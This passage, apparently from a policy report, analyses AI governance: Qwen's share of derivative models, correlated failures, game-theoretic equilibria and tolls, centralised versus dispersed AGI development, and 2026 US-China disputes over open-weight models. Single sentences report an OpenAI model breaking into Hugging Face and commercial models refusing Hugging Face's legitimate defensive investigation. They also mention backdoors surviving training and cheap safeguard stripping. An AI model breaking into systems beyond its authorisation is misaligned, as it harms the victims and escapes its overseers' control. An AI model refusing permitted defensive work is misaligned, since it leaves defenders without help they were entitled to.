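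*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counted new derivatives, the models that others had adapted from them. Later figures come from Hugging Face's own reports, as relayed by Constellation Research and, for the latest count, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face最新报告*, 2026).

| Measure | Date | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives of the tracked models | January 2024 | 1% |
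| Share of new derivatives of the tracked models | February 2026 | 69% |
| All derivatives on Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| All derivatives on Hugging Face | About 1 December 2026 | Over 170,000 |

Meta's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Alibaba itself claims over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, presumably because it counts differently.

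The 69% figure exaggerates how much of the world's AI depends on Qwen. It covers only derivatives of the tracked language models and leaves out any with five or fewer downloads. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million public models of all kinds, and known Qwen derivatives make up less than 6% of them. Many derivatives have few users, and Qwen is a family of hundreds of models that don't necessarily share every flaw. Usage data look quite different. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026, and Xiaomi handled 27%.

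The derivative count is too low in another respect. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* notes that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch but began fine-tuning it on text generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Inkling could have picked up some of Kimi's faults without counting as a derivative. Sequoia, an investment firm that wants more American base models, also points out that users can't prove a downloaded model has no hidden backdoor and that implanted behaviour can survive later training, though it doesn't accuse any particular model of having a backdoor.

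As in the earlier example of 100 developers, a shared base model makes failures happen together without changing their average number. Suppose there are 100 AI products, and each base model has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that disables every product built on it. Suppose also that the harm grows with the square of the number of products that fail together, because repair teams and substitutes run out.

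| Base models used by the 100 products | Most products one flaw can disable | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with one product each | 1 | 2 |
| Four, with 25 products each | 25 | 26 |
| One with 69, one with 11 and 20 with one each | 69 | 50 |
| One for all | 100 | 100 |

The third row uses Qwen's and Meta's shares of new derivatives and, for simplicity, gives every other product its own base model. Adding one product to the most popular base raises the average harm by about 1.4, compared with 0.03 for an unused base. The developer has no reason to care about this difference, because the product is equally likely to fail on either base. The added harm is an externality that a regulator could in theory charge for.

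However, popular models also get more scrutiny. If extra testing cut the most popular base model's yearly chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.25%, the harm in the third row would fall from 50 to about 14, which is less than with four equally popular models without the extra testing. Paying for thorough tests of the most popular base models therefore seems more promising than charging people to use those models. It also takes far fewer transactions, and a regulator doesn't have to find 170,000 mostly small projects.

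Feedback has not locked developers into one base model so far. European models, mainly Mistral's, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and only 4% two years later. Developers can evidently switch quickly when a better model appears. But they can't switch on the day somebody discovers a flaw, and existing products may stay on the old model for years.

### Is this more than hindsight?

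A fair objection is that complex-systems research explains surprises after they happen and seldom helps a regulator decide which incentive to set. Almost any disaster can be called a cascade, and none of the three principles determines how large a fine should be. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that others still have to work out suitable risk thresholds for specific settings.

The recall example shows how hard that will be, because the regulator has to wait for some of the evidence that would justify acting early. It needs to know whether the flaw is doubling or spreading steadily, but in either case the flaw has reached 200 companies after one week. After two weeks it has reached 400 companies if it is doubling and 300 if it is spreading steadily, and the regulator might still struggle to tell which is happening if some companies haven't reported the flaw.

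Paz suggests simulating a policy, including how people would adapt to it, before adopting it. The proposal draws on a study of dropout among engineering students, for whom rigid course requirements can turn one failed exam into years of delay. Universities can observe how thousands of students respond to a new rule, but nobody has comparable records for AI developers, so a simulation has to assume much of what it is supposed to find out. In the race simulations described earlier, for instance, the benefit of a network almost vanished when the researchers changed how payoffs added up.

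Complex-systems research can still help before a disaster, though it is more useful for choosing where to apply an incentive than for deciding how large it should be. For example, researchers could test now whether derivatives inherit flaws by taking an attack that works on a Qwen model and counting how many of the model's derivatives are also vulnerable. If most resist the attack, shared ancestry matters less than the table suggests. If few resist it, money for testing should go to the base model.

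### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

A regulator who knew every payoff might still struggle to predict the result. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random, as people do in rock-paper-scissors. His proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one.

To see why this can be hard, imagine a building whose rooms are joined by one-way corridors, with at most one corridor leading into each room and at most one leading out. A visitor starts in a room that has a way out but no way in. The visitor can never return to a room, because the starting room has no way in and the only way into any other room has already been used, so the walk must eventually reach a dead end. Each step is easy, but the walk may pass through almost every room. If each room's number has 100 binary digits, there can be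 about 10³⁰ rooms.

Computer scientists call the class of problems with this structure PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for every other problem in the class. Chen and Deng then proved the same for games with only two players. Most experts doubt that a fast method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

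These results concern the hardest cases as games grow, and have little bearing on small games. If ten interchangeable developers each choose between caution and haste, 20 numbers describe the entire game, and anyone can solve it by hand. If the ten all differ, the game has 1,024 outcomes, which a computer can still handle easily. With 100 different developers, there are about 10³⁰ outcomes, too many to list the payoffs for each one, so the game can be described only if the payoffs follow some simple pattern. In practice, a regulator would lack reliable estimates of the payoffs long before it lacked computing power.

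The difficulty of finding an equilibrium undermines the assumption that developers will reach one just because it exists. If no computer can find the equilibrium of a complicated game in a reasonable time, there is no obvious reason to expect a market to find it. Developers can still be predictable, since they may follow simple habits, like the people in the race experiment who tended to match their rival's last choice.

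Regulators should therefore prefer schemes that developers can respond to without predicting one another. With the charge of 2.5 on haste in the first example, caution is better for a developer whatever the others do. A bonus that developers receive only if all of them meet a target is more fragile, because each has to guess what the rest will do.

### What developers can learn by trial and error

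Another kind of equilibrium is easier to reach. Suppose two developers can each launch a service now or wait, and a simultaneous launch would overload a network they both depend on. Each gets these payoffs:

| A developer's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 2 |

If the two developers can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to launch with probability one-third, which gives each an average payoff of 4.67. A mediator can raise that average to 5 by picking at random among the three outcomes in which at most one developer launches, then privately telling each developer what to do. A developer told to wait knows that its rival is equally likely to launch or wait, so it obeys because it expects 4 from waiting and 3.5 from launching. A developer told to launch also obeys, because it knows that its rival will wait.

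Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Traffic lights work in much the same way. For a game whose payoffs fit in a table, a computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under simple constraints.

Players can approach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000), each player considers how much more they would have earned if they had replaced one choice with another every time they made it. The larger this regret, the more likely they are to switch. If everyone does this, the overall pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

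That is encouraging if we want to predict markets in which developers set prices or release updates every week, but less so if we want to make those markets safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for everybody to be hasty, so players who learn from regret will end up racing. The procedure also needs many rounds, and a race to AGI may have only one. A game can also have many correlated equilibria, some much worse than others, and the theorem doesn't predict which of them the players will approach.

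AI systems proved several famous results in theoretical computer science in 2026, but the two most relevant to incentive design don't change which equilibria are practical to compute. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are as hard to find as exact ones. That may limit a regulator searching for the best of many possible sets of rules, but it doesn't settle how hard PPAD problems are. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) explains a method for linear programming that OpenAI released in November. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. This improves the theory behind computing correlated equilibria, which was already practical, but doesn't help compute Nash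 equilibria.

### Two roads and a toll

A regulator may not need to predict a game's exact outcome if it can limit how bad that outcome will be. Computer scientists measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between two roads to the same town. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip takes an hour. If half of them used each road, those on the narrow one would need only half an hour, and the average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. Selfish choice therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as the optimum.

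Each driver on the narrow road delays the others by a total of *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers on that road, and pays nothing for it. At the best division of traffic, this externality is half an hour. A toll worth half an hour raises the cost of the narrow road to *x* + ½ hours, which equals the wide road's one hour when *x* is ½. Half the drivers then choose each road without anyone telling them to.

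The toll doesn't have to be exact. At half or one and a half times the right level, it still achieves three-quarters of the possible saving. But drivers gain nothing unless they get the money back, because the toll and the travel time together are still equivalent to an hour's travel for everyone. AI developers might oppose an efficient charge for the same reason. Returning the revenue would help, though equal refunds per account would encourage developers to open accounts under false identities.

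Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that selfish choice never costs more than 4/3 of the optimum on any network, however large, if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. It would be a mistake to apply this reassuring number to AI, because it depends on the straight line. If the narrow road takes *x*ᵈ hours, a higher *d* means that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows down abruptly:

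| Steepness (*d*) | Cost of selfish choice compared with the optimum | Best share on the narrow road | Right toll (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 58% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 79% | 0.91 |

There is no upper limit as *d* grows. Thresholds and cascades produce such steep curves, which connects the two meanings of complexity. A system that has coped well with a growing number of hasty developers may be close to the point where one more does great damage. Even then, a rough toll is better than none. If the true steepness is 10 and the regulator charges only 0.5, the toll still achieves about 65% of the possible saving.

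To set a toll for AI, a regulator would need to know how much one more hasty act adds to everyone else's expected losses. It would need this figure for the best level of haste, which may be far from today's, and to find that level it would need to know what developers gain from haste. It would also have to define haste in terms inspectors can observe, and find the people responsible. Road authorities can avoid most of this by counting cars, adjusting the toll and counting again the next month. Regulators could do the same for common and fairly harmless failures, such as chatbots giving customers wrong information, but they can't use trial and error to find the right toll for risking a catastrophe.

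### How much communication does agreement take?

Developers who could agree on the risks might need fewer tolls. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication a group of people and AI systems needs to reach agreement. *N* agents consider *M* questions, and each question has up to *D* possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates for every question are within *ε* of one another, with a chance of failure of at most *δ*. Leaving out constant factors, the main results are:

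| Agents | Communication or time | What the bound means |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoners | *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages | This much is enough |
| Any agents | *MN*² log(1/*ε*) bits | Some cases need at least this much |
| Limited reasoners, with noisy messages | Time that grows exponentially with *N*²*D* | This much is enough |

The number of states, *D*, is about a billion for a question that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. Going from two agents to ten multiplies the first part of the top bound by 25 and the second part by about 78,000. Nayebi concludes that agreement on many questions among many agents may be impractical even if everyone cooperates. In a later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi stresses that no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching agreement once there are enough agents or questions.

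The most alarming figures are less informative than they look, because they are only upper limits on how long a particular procedure takes. For two limited reasoners who answer one question with a single possible state and a tolerance of ½, the formula gives a number with about 26 billion digits, even though each can look at that state and get the same answer.

Only the lower bound could prove that agreement is hard, and it seems to overstate how quickly communication grows with the number of agents. In the proof, each agent holds a number, and all of them have to agree on a rescaled total. Nayebi adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 10% chance of failure, the pairs add up to about 27,000 bits. About 3,300 bits are enough if 99 agents send rounded numbers to the remaining agent, which adds them up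 and sends back the total. With a coordinator like this, the number of bits grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, though adding more questions still requires more bits.

For AI developers, this supports Nayebi's advice to be selective about what to agree on. Ten companies could agree on one test and one limit far more easily than on everything that makes a model safe. A shared evaluator could act as the coordinator if the companies trust it with their results.

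But developers rarely fail to agree because agreement takes too much communication. The agents in Nayebi's model report honestly and want to agree, while a developer may gain by exaggerating its rival's risks and hiding its own. Better communication would help where developers race because each wrongly thinks its own AI is safer, or where two countries see different dangers, but it wouldn't end a prisoner's dilemma, even if both developers agreed on every payoff.

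## Should there be fewer developers, or better incentives for many?

Most of the schemes described so far are meant to change what developers do, without changing how many there are. A government could also try to change the number. Most of the race models predict that fewer frontier developers would mean less danger, but those models include only the risk of a disaster. People who debate this in practice also worry about who would control the remaining developers.

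### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*) that the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, with the US government in charge. He thinks a startup is "simply not equipped" to run the country's most important defence project, and that private labs have no hope of keeping out foreign spies without government help. In 2024, a US commission on relations with China called for a similar effort, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

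The philosopher William MacAskill also wants a single project, but an international one. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and rules that make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists the founders as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest, share the returns, and ban frontier training outside the project. China is not a founder, so unless it joined, the plan could still leave two blocs racing.

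Both plans are attractive because a developer without rivals can spend time on safety without losing a race, and inspectors have only one place to visit. Licensing a few companies, or letting them merge, would bring some of the same benefits. A compromise would give one closely watched project a monopoly on the largest training runs and let private companies compete to adapt and sell the results. The project would then have less chance to charge monopoly prices or use its own models for lobbying, if someone could enforce the split.

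### Many developers under common rules

Supporters of common rules think governments can get most of the safety benefit of a merger without merging any labs. Gan's race model supports this view, because in the model a common pace lowers the risk far more than halving the number of labs does.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good overall. They tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power, and they would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a single project. The company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026 take roughly the same position. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects to need powerful AI for defence but says "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison 2026).

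One objection is that rules go out of date. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek reported training a near-frontier model for about $6 million, although that figure covers only the final training run. Another objection is that safety laws usually exempt the military, which may be the developer most willing to take risks.

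### Spreading AI and strengthening defences

Both objections come from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who favours d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that work without a central authority. He distrusts plans to achieve safety through central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His main example is Covid, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to describe as airborne.

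Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, cheap testers detect it, and 60% of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home. Defences like these can work without everyone being careful. Suppose that, without any defences, each infected person would infect three others. If filters halve this to 1.5, and 60% of infected people then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, even though 40% of people ignored the advice.

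Buterin would still make users liable for the harm they cause with AI. He would also hold companies that deploy or develop it liable, because many users couldn't pay. He suggests making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone with a vulnerable system a reason to secure it.

If that weren't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no country could exempt its army. In an emergency, the signatories could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. If compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, that would return it to its level of about two to four years earlier. The plan is surprisingly centralised given that Buterin favours dispersing power, since it works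 only because a few firms make the chips. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because anything a supercomputer can do today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Advocates of open models make a more commercial version of the argument. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote that open weights keep AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". In another letter, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that denying American startups access to foreign models would entrench incumbents. Yann LeCun made a similar complaint earlier, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He accused OpenAI and others of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would benefit them, according to Verdict's *will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*.

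These advocates also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta was publishing its own weights when LeCun made the accusation. But a rule can both reduce danger and protect incumbents, so knowing who gains from it doesn't settle whether it is good.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share something that each of them could overuse, such as a fishing ground. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had managed such resources for generations without the private ownership or state control that many economists thought necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was fair enough to last for centuries, and compliance was easy to check by counting cows.

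Ostrom's later work favoured polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes make rules and have partly overlapping responsibilities. For AI, these authorities could include insurers, hosting sites, auditors, national regulators and treaty bodies. Krier, an AI governance specialist, applies similar thinking to AI agents. Krier compares relying on one well-aligned system to trusting "a single supposedly benevolent king", and would instead surround agents with monitors, permissions and logs that still work when some agents misbehave.

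Overlap between authorities helps only if their checks are cumulative. Suppose three authorities each catch 60% of dangerous releases and make independent mistakes. If a developer needs approval from all three, 6% of dangerous releases get through. If it needs approval from only one and can try each in turn, 78% get through.

Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. The verdicts in this table are rough judgements:

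| Condition | Frontier developers | People who adapt published models |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Mostly: about a dozen known organisations | No: anyone can join |
| Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match burdens | Partly: compute thresholds miss some strong models | Rarely: many licences allow almost anything |
| Those affected help make the rules | Partly: companies do, the public has less say | Hardly |
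| Monitors answer to the users | Partly: six US companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 | Hardly |
| Penalties start small and grow | Partly: regulators can fine, restrict or recall | Weakly: banned developers can return under new names |
| Disputes are cheap and quick to settle | No, least of all between the US and China | No |
| The state lets users organise themselves | Unclear, because of antitrust law | Mostly |
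| Small bodies sit within larger ones | Partly: there is no effective world body | Partly: some sites and networks have rules |

The frontier developers mostly meet one condition and partly meet five. That is a reasonable start, which could be improved by giving them a legal way to discuss safety and a quick way to settle disputes. People who adapt published models are much further from meeting the conditions.

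Meeting all eight may also not be enough. The groups in Ostrom's main cases had between 50 and 15,000 members, who often knew one another and bore much of the loss from overuse. They could also see catches shrink in time to change their rules. An AI catastrophe may come without such a warning and hurt mostly outsiders. Ostrom's approach therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms, where the authorities can learn from one another's mistakes.

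### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, people holding these positions argued about whether Americans should use Chinese models. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* calls the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. By August, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

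Price explains much of this. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per word fragment. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. A company that moved that share of its work to a model at one-thirtieth of the price would pay about 8% of its old bill. If a ban then forced it back to the expensive model, its costs would rise to about 12 times as much.

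The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China began investigating this use in April and published their findings on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. They think a model would be harder to remove, because people can rename it and build it into other products. They also say that anyone can strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute. As an early warning, they cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October by someone who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

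However, the committees also found that American companies lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance they wanted. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they recommended a national initiative to build one, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. If the initiative worked, it would increase the number of capable open-weight developers. The committees are therefore less worried about the number of developers than about which country's laws apply to them.

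Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks but praises the idea of an American alternative. The Atlantic Council article proposes that regulators punish harmful conduct instead of banning code. It cites the July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial models refused to do the work.

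The suspicion that safety rules protect incumbents came up again. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open weights. Both companies face pressure to cut their prices.

Neither government had imposed a general ban on open weights by late November:

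| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | US Department of Homeland Security | Excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Order made public |
| 16 October | Chinese ministries | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, but exporters must already register |
| 16 November | US Commerce Department | Licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access | Interim final rule |
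| 20 November | House committees | Ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Recommendation |

American officials seem to prefer discouraging the use of Chinese AI models to banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes a mixture of purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. This approach may already be working. Cursor, whose coding product is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor may also have had other reasons, since its owner, SpaceX, develops competing models.

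The Chinese draft could matter more, because it applies before publication. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict weights and source code for models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does, or that rank in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The law firm Akin considers the scope unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

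China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports could get automatic licences. On 22 October an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Open releases can therefore continue for now, but the Chinese government would have a way to stop them.

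### Can defence keep up with attack?

Much of the disagreement over d/acc depends on whether there should be fewer developers or better incentives for many. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf. Kokotajlo (2025), who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be aligned, whatever other defences exist, and favours international coordination to govern AGI development.

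In the discussion below Kokotajlo's comments, Davidson argued that an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure, so an aligned AI six months behind might still be in time. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but thought that making an AI safe might take more than three months. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data, so the defenders' AI might share the attackers' flaws.

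The evidence from cyber security is mixed. Mozilla quickly fixed hundreds of flaws that AI had found, while volunteer maintainers fell far behind. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself, and whoever attacked the South Korean banks seems to have used one too. If small organisations kept falling behind even with free tools and paid help, supporters of d/acc would have good reason to favour more control over releases. Their critics should worry less if losses from attacks stay flat for several years while open models keep improving. Neither result would be strong evidence about biological attacks, because defences against those, such as air filters, take far longer to install than a software patch.

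### Would a single developer be careful and accountable?

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so together they have a 9.6% chance of at least one. A single project that was twice as careful would have a 1% chance. But if the people in charge might also use AI to seize power, and that would be equally bad, the single project is the safer choice only if the chance of this is below about 8.7%. (The comparison assumes that nobody could seize power if there were five developers, which favours dispersal.)

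Nobody has good evidence for a number like 8.7%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to everyone else, including whether they get any power back. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would ease much of this worry.

A single project also might not be careful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* warns that if a government creates it to beat China, slowing down may become politically harder even with a large lead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because work continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Soviet spies also got the project's secrets. Forethought notes that a single AI project could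 spend more on security but might also provoke larger attacks.

Supporters of a single project could strengthen their case by showing that its safeguards work on a smaller project. For example, a government lab could give outside inspectors the power to halt its training runs, and obey them when stopping was inconvenient. Supporters of many developers should be less confident if one company pulls far ahead anyway, because they would have the concentration they fear without public control.

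### Can dispersal still be reversed?

Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can still influence which models come next. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risk if they apply at the right chokepoints, such as chips and a developer's decision to publish. As a government delays, developers publish more capable models, which it can then no longer control.

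In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht argues that governments have mostly let a technology disperse when they noticed its importance too late. The US government, for example, tried with little success to regain control over the internet's naming system. Governments noticed AI's importance early, so Leicht expects them to resist giving up control.

Small models that run on consumer chips have recently trailed the frontier by a year or less, which makes Buterin's five years look too long. But well-funded developers trained most of those models and chose to publish them. If China withheld its best weights for a year and the gap for everyone else grew sharply, that would suggest a few governments could still reverse much of the dispersal at the frontier. A frontier-scale training run on scattered machines would be strong evidence that they couldn't.

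### Can rules reach foreign developers?

American sanctions have not stopped Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 despite being on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The House committees say US government evaluators identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

The November rule on remote access closes one gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips in one data centre or several linked ones. That is far fewer than the 300,000 in Colossus 1, but 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about seven and a half months. The rule should slow a Chinese company that wants to train a new frontier model abroad, but it should do little to stop one from fine-tuning an existing model.

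Cutting foreigners off can also encourage them to find or build alternatives. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. Any government that fears being cut off has a reason to fund its own developer, so a country that uses its control over AI may lose some of that control.

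China's draft offers another way to restrain Chinese developers, because their own government would enforce it. If, in their first decisions, Chinese officials refuse a licence for a strong open model because it is too good at hacking, common rules between the two countries will look more realistic. If they use the licences only to protect Chinese industry, or approve everything, other countries will have to put more effort into defence.
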